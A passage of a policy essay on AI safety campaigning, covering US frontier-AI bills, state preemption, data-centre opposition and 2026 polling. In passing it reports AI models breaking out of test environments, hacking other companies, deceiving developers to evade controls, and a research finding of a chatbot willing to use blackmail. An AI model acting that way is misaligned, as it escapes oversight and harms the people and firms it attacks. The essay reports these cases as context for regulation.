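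| RAISE Act, New York (law) | Catastrophe | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Dangerous frontier models | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Dangerous frontier models | Government approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Dangerous frontier models | Government testers inside companies, binding standards | Yes, and it could limit the pace of development |

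The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

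The sponsors of these bills mostly don't argue from chatbots or data centres. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) criticises companies for writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other firms. Two months earlier, Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, had made a broader argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote of an "existential threat to humankind", of developers losing control of AI agents, and of Congress's failure to regulate social media. He used the older harm as a reason to act early this time, rather than asking voters to care about chatbots first.

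### The fight over state laws

Congress nearly stopped states from enforcing laws like these. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version made the ban a condition of receiving federal money.

The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Musicians wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices. Child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots and social media, and campaigners on catastrophic risk wanted them to be free to regulate frontier AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the ban with an exemption for child safety, but advocates pointed out that the exemption wouldn't protect any law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on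 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. The child-safety groups were mainly defending their own laws, but they also kept SB 53 possible. This is the clearest case so far of concern about present harms helping the campaign for frontier limits, and parents didn't need to worry about extinction for that to happen.

However, the alliance had an easy job because the ban threatened all its members at once. Opponents could split the alliance by exempting the popular laws and overriding the rest, and the federal government soon tried something similar. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would override many of these laws. The draft was to exempt laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure, but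 the order included no such exemption for laws on frontier AI.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so the frontier laws were an obvious target. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, was also meant to set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

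By December the idea had lost ground. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally backing the revised FRONTIER Act. Public opinion may have contributed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which only 16% overall, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. This was the least popular proposal tested.

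### Can a narrow law grow?

Those who want to start from present harms think one law leads to another. In their view, a visible harm draws attention, and politicians respond by giving a public body the power to deal with the harm. Later scandals give them reasons to extend that body's powers, until the body covers dangers nobody had in mind at the beginning.

There is decent evidence that a visible harm brings attention. Google searches for AI regulation rose after the death of Adam Raine, and Garcia's campaign over her son's death led to a law, SB 243. But attention doesn't always produce a regulator. SB 243 relies on lawsuits by people who suffer harm and on yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It created no body that could later regulate frontier models. New York's RAISE Act did create an office to oversee frontier developers, and campaigners got it by asking for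 a frontier law.

Britain's Online Safety Act is the example that best supports the theory. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017 after looking at a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. Her father, Ian, told her story to the press in January 2019, and within three months the government had proposed a legal duty of care for internet companies. In 2022, a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Act the following year.

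The Act covers fraud, terrorism and child abuse images as well as self-harm, and lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ministers have since added new offences. After people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women, the government moved to bring more chatbots under the Act. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but the government refused. The law began with a visible harm to children and has survived and grown, as the theory predicts.

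But there are three reasons to doubt that a chatbot law would grow into a limit on frontier models in the same way. The first is that British officials already had a broad plan when Molly died. The government had published its internet safety strategy a month earlier, in October 2017, and her story strengthened the case for it by connecting it to a real person. This gives AI campaigners a reason to have a frontier bill ready before the next scandal.

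Each extension of the Act also dealt with what people see, share or receive from an online service, and ministers dropped a planned duty concerning legal but harmful material for adults. Ofcom may be able to punish a company for what its chatbot tells a child, but it would need a new law before it could stop the company from training a much more capable model.

This route was also slow. Nearly six years passed between Molly's death and the Act, and the main protections for children took effect only in July 2025. If Hashim and colleagues are right that 18 months is a very long wait for frontier rules, it is hard to recommend relying only on a route that takes most of a decade.

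American law on greenhouse gases shows another way for the theory to fail. Officials did extend a law about smog to carbon dioxide, but a later administration decided that the extension had never been legal.

### Which harms share a cause with catastrophe

The main argument against starting from present harms is that laws tend to address only the harm campaigners publicized. Age checks and better procedures for responding to suicidal users would address a complaint about chatbots and children, and legislators who have heard only that complaint have no reason to add a rule about weapons. If the campaigners then bring up weapons, they may seem to have used children's safety as a pretext.

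Some people in AI safety reply that the two problems are one, because in both cases developers can't reliably make their systems do what people want. A company that can't stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide shouldn't expect to control a far more powerful system. On this view, a campaign about present harms isn't hiding anything.

That is true of some present harms but not others, and it also matters whether the cheapest fix would deal with the shared source.

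Models that deceive their developers or break into other systems are the clearest case of a shared cause. SB 53 already links some of these cases to catastrophe by requiring developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Politicians made the same connection after an OpenAI model hacked other systems in 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it. The bill would also require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). In this case, a present harm led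 directly to a proposed rule on frontier models, without an intermediate law on something else.

Even so, a company could patch the particular weakness that let a model out and carry on. A rule that covers only the last break-in would be like a soot filter, which leaves the carbon dioxide in the exhaust. The shared cause gives campaigners a better argument for a general rule, but they still have to ask for that rule explicitly.

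Testing chatbots before release could help with both harm to children and the dangers of advanced AI. But a company can also block users under 18, which would protect many children and leave the model just as powerful.

Job loss may share more of its cause with catastrophic risk than any other everyday complaint about AI, since a model that can replace a skilled engineer is also closer to doing dangerous work without human help. A cap on what models can do would reduce both risks. But hardly any politician responds to unemployment by proposing such a cap. They are more likely to offer retraining, benefits or a tax, and models would keep improving under any of these.

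Biased hiring software has a weaker link to catastrophe. Some of the most harmful systems are too simple for any frontier law to cover, and an employer can stop using them without any change to the most advanced models.

A data centre's use of local water has hardly any link at all.

### What people want when they oppose a data centre

Data centres are different, because companies can't train or run frontier models without a great deal of computing power. Opposition to data centres has also been effective. In the United States, it stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By then, more than 800 local groups were organising in 49 states. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes.

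No campaign about catastrophe has come close to obstructing AI companies on this scale, measured in dollars. But a company that loses one site can look for another, and a delayed project may still open. Local refusals probably raise costs and slow some construction. They would limit frontier AI only if they became so common that companies ran out of places to build, or if a government halted construction nationally, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

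An AI Policy Institute survey suggests that some residents who oppose data centres want safety rules for AI, and so might not drop their opposition if a company only promised to pay for its own electricity and recycle its water. When likely voters had to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems would have to follow safety rules.

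The proposed rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers. They did not address water, noise or power bills, yet they reduced support for the ban by 19 percentage points. Many voters apparently see a data centre as a symbol of an industry that nobody controls. If so, frontier campaigners can offer these voters limits on that industry.

The result is also good news for AI companies, who could win planning permission by accepting rules they find acceptable. The survey can't show which rule made the difference, and worker retraining may have mattered more than extreme risks. Respondents also had only an imagined data centre to consider. Residents looking at a real map in a town meeting may care much more about noise.

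### Speaking of extinction directly

Some groups think campaigns should start with the danger they fear most. ControlAI, a British non-profit, tells politicians plainly that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. With a very small team, it persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to back a public statement. They agreed that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security, and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

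That is a much more specific request than "regulate AI", and ControlAI won support for it by talking about catastrophe. This is good evidence that politicians can hear the argument without dismissing it. But a politician risks little by signing a statement, and Britain still has no law that limits frontier models. Politicians who agree to meet ControlAI are also probably more open to its message than their colleagues.

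ControlAI now also tries to reach the public, mainly by paying popular video makers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. View counts don't measure whether viewers believed the message. The title can also greatly affect how many views a video gets. The video maker Drew Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that a video about a chatbot's willingness to use blackmail had done poorly until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research. It then got 10 million views. The change may have been defensible, but campaigners who go too far in choosing titles to attract views could end up with headlines like those that attributed every heat death to climate change.

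Signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, so the two are a poor comparison of public support, though supporters of the present-harms approach often make it. They point out that PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew around 300 people to its largest march, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. More than 100,000 people signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public wants it. The Pennsylvania petition does show that a small number of people can win when they ask a local council for one clear decision, but frontier campaigners have no equivalent council to petition.

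The same institute has also built a coalition that mixes the two approaches. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank all endorsed its declaration of AI priorities, which included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears. They don't need to if they support the same rule, but people who endorse "accountability" may want very different rules.

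Some people object to the attention given to catastrophe. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the newspaper that heavy funding of the opposing camps had polarised the subject just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her complaint is about how policymakers spend their time, so the finding that extinction headlines don't reduce readers' concern about present harms doesn't address it.

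A few doctors have tried to combine both kinds of harm in one health argument. In May 2023 Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, some of them leading members of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in *BMJ Global Health*. They warned about surveillance and manipulation, autonomous weapons, and the damage to health if machines took people's jobs. They also warned about AI that could improve itself and escape human control, and called for a moratorium on developing it until there was effective regulation.

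Like the joint editorial on climate change, the article moved from ordinary illness to the end of civilisation. But emissions cause both the present and the future harms of climate change, whereas the doctors' most drastic remedy, a moratorium on self-improving AI, addressed only the last of the serious dangers they listed. It would do little about the cameras and databases that governments already use to watch people. Still, the article was an early call for a real limit on frontier AI. Three years later, the SAFE AI Act would give a regulator the power to impose something similar.

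### What the polls of 2026 can tell campaigners

Americans in 2026 say they want limits on AI and fear it could cause a catastrophe. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

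The AI Policy Institute's June survey is more useful on policy because it asked people to choose between alternatives. Likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The standards in the question had to prevent AI from evading human control or helping to make biological weapons. Likely voters also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans differed by only a few points on most of these questions.

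Some of the more dramatic figures need care. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That sounds like a large majority for a pause. But when people had to choose between safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, only 21% chose the ban. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and most voters seem to want strong conditions on development more than a halt. (The institute exists to turn public concern about AI into policy, so it had no reason to make regulation sound unattractive.)

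None of these results shows how much people care. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. That may be changing. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll in about 15 countries, including the United States, Nigeria and Vietnam, that placed AI ahead of immigration and energy security as a concern. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they are only weak evidence of a rise.

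A more discouraging claim has circulated among AI safety campaigners, that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings about extinction increased. The figures are attributed to the Seismic Foundation's survey, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite the same survey as showing that concern had held steady at around 60%. If concern had in fact fallen that far, it would be a strong argument for talking about something else.

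The fall from 67% to 36% is very probably a mistake. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the results, describes a single survey and gives no earlier figures for comparison. Its only 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. A fall to 36% would also be hard to reconcile with other polls from that summer. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of Americans were concerned about losing human oversight in the use of AI.

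The claim that concern held steady at 60% is also weakly supported. Trippenbach and colleagues base it on a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey from 2025, and two surveys of different populations can't establish a trend. Wording alone can change the result substantially. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a figure of 69% from the same people who produced the 85%, a gap of 16 points. These surveys suggest that a majority was concerned in 2025, but they don't show whether that share had gone up or down.

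Even a reliable trend wouldn't settle the argument about dilution. Between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, Americans read about teenagers who had died after talking to chatbots, watched videos about extinction, fought data centres, and learned that AI models had broken into real companies. Every camp could claim credit for a rise in concern about catastrophe over those months, or blame another camp for a fall. To separate the causes, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly and record which of these stories each person had seen. Even then, the results could mislead, because people who already feared AI might have clicked on more of the stories.
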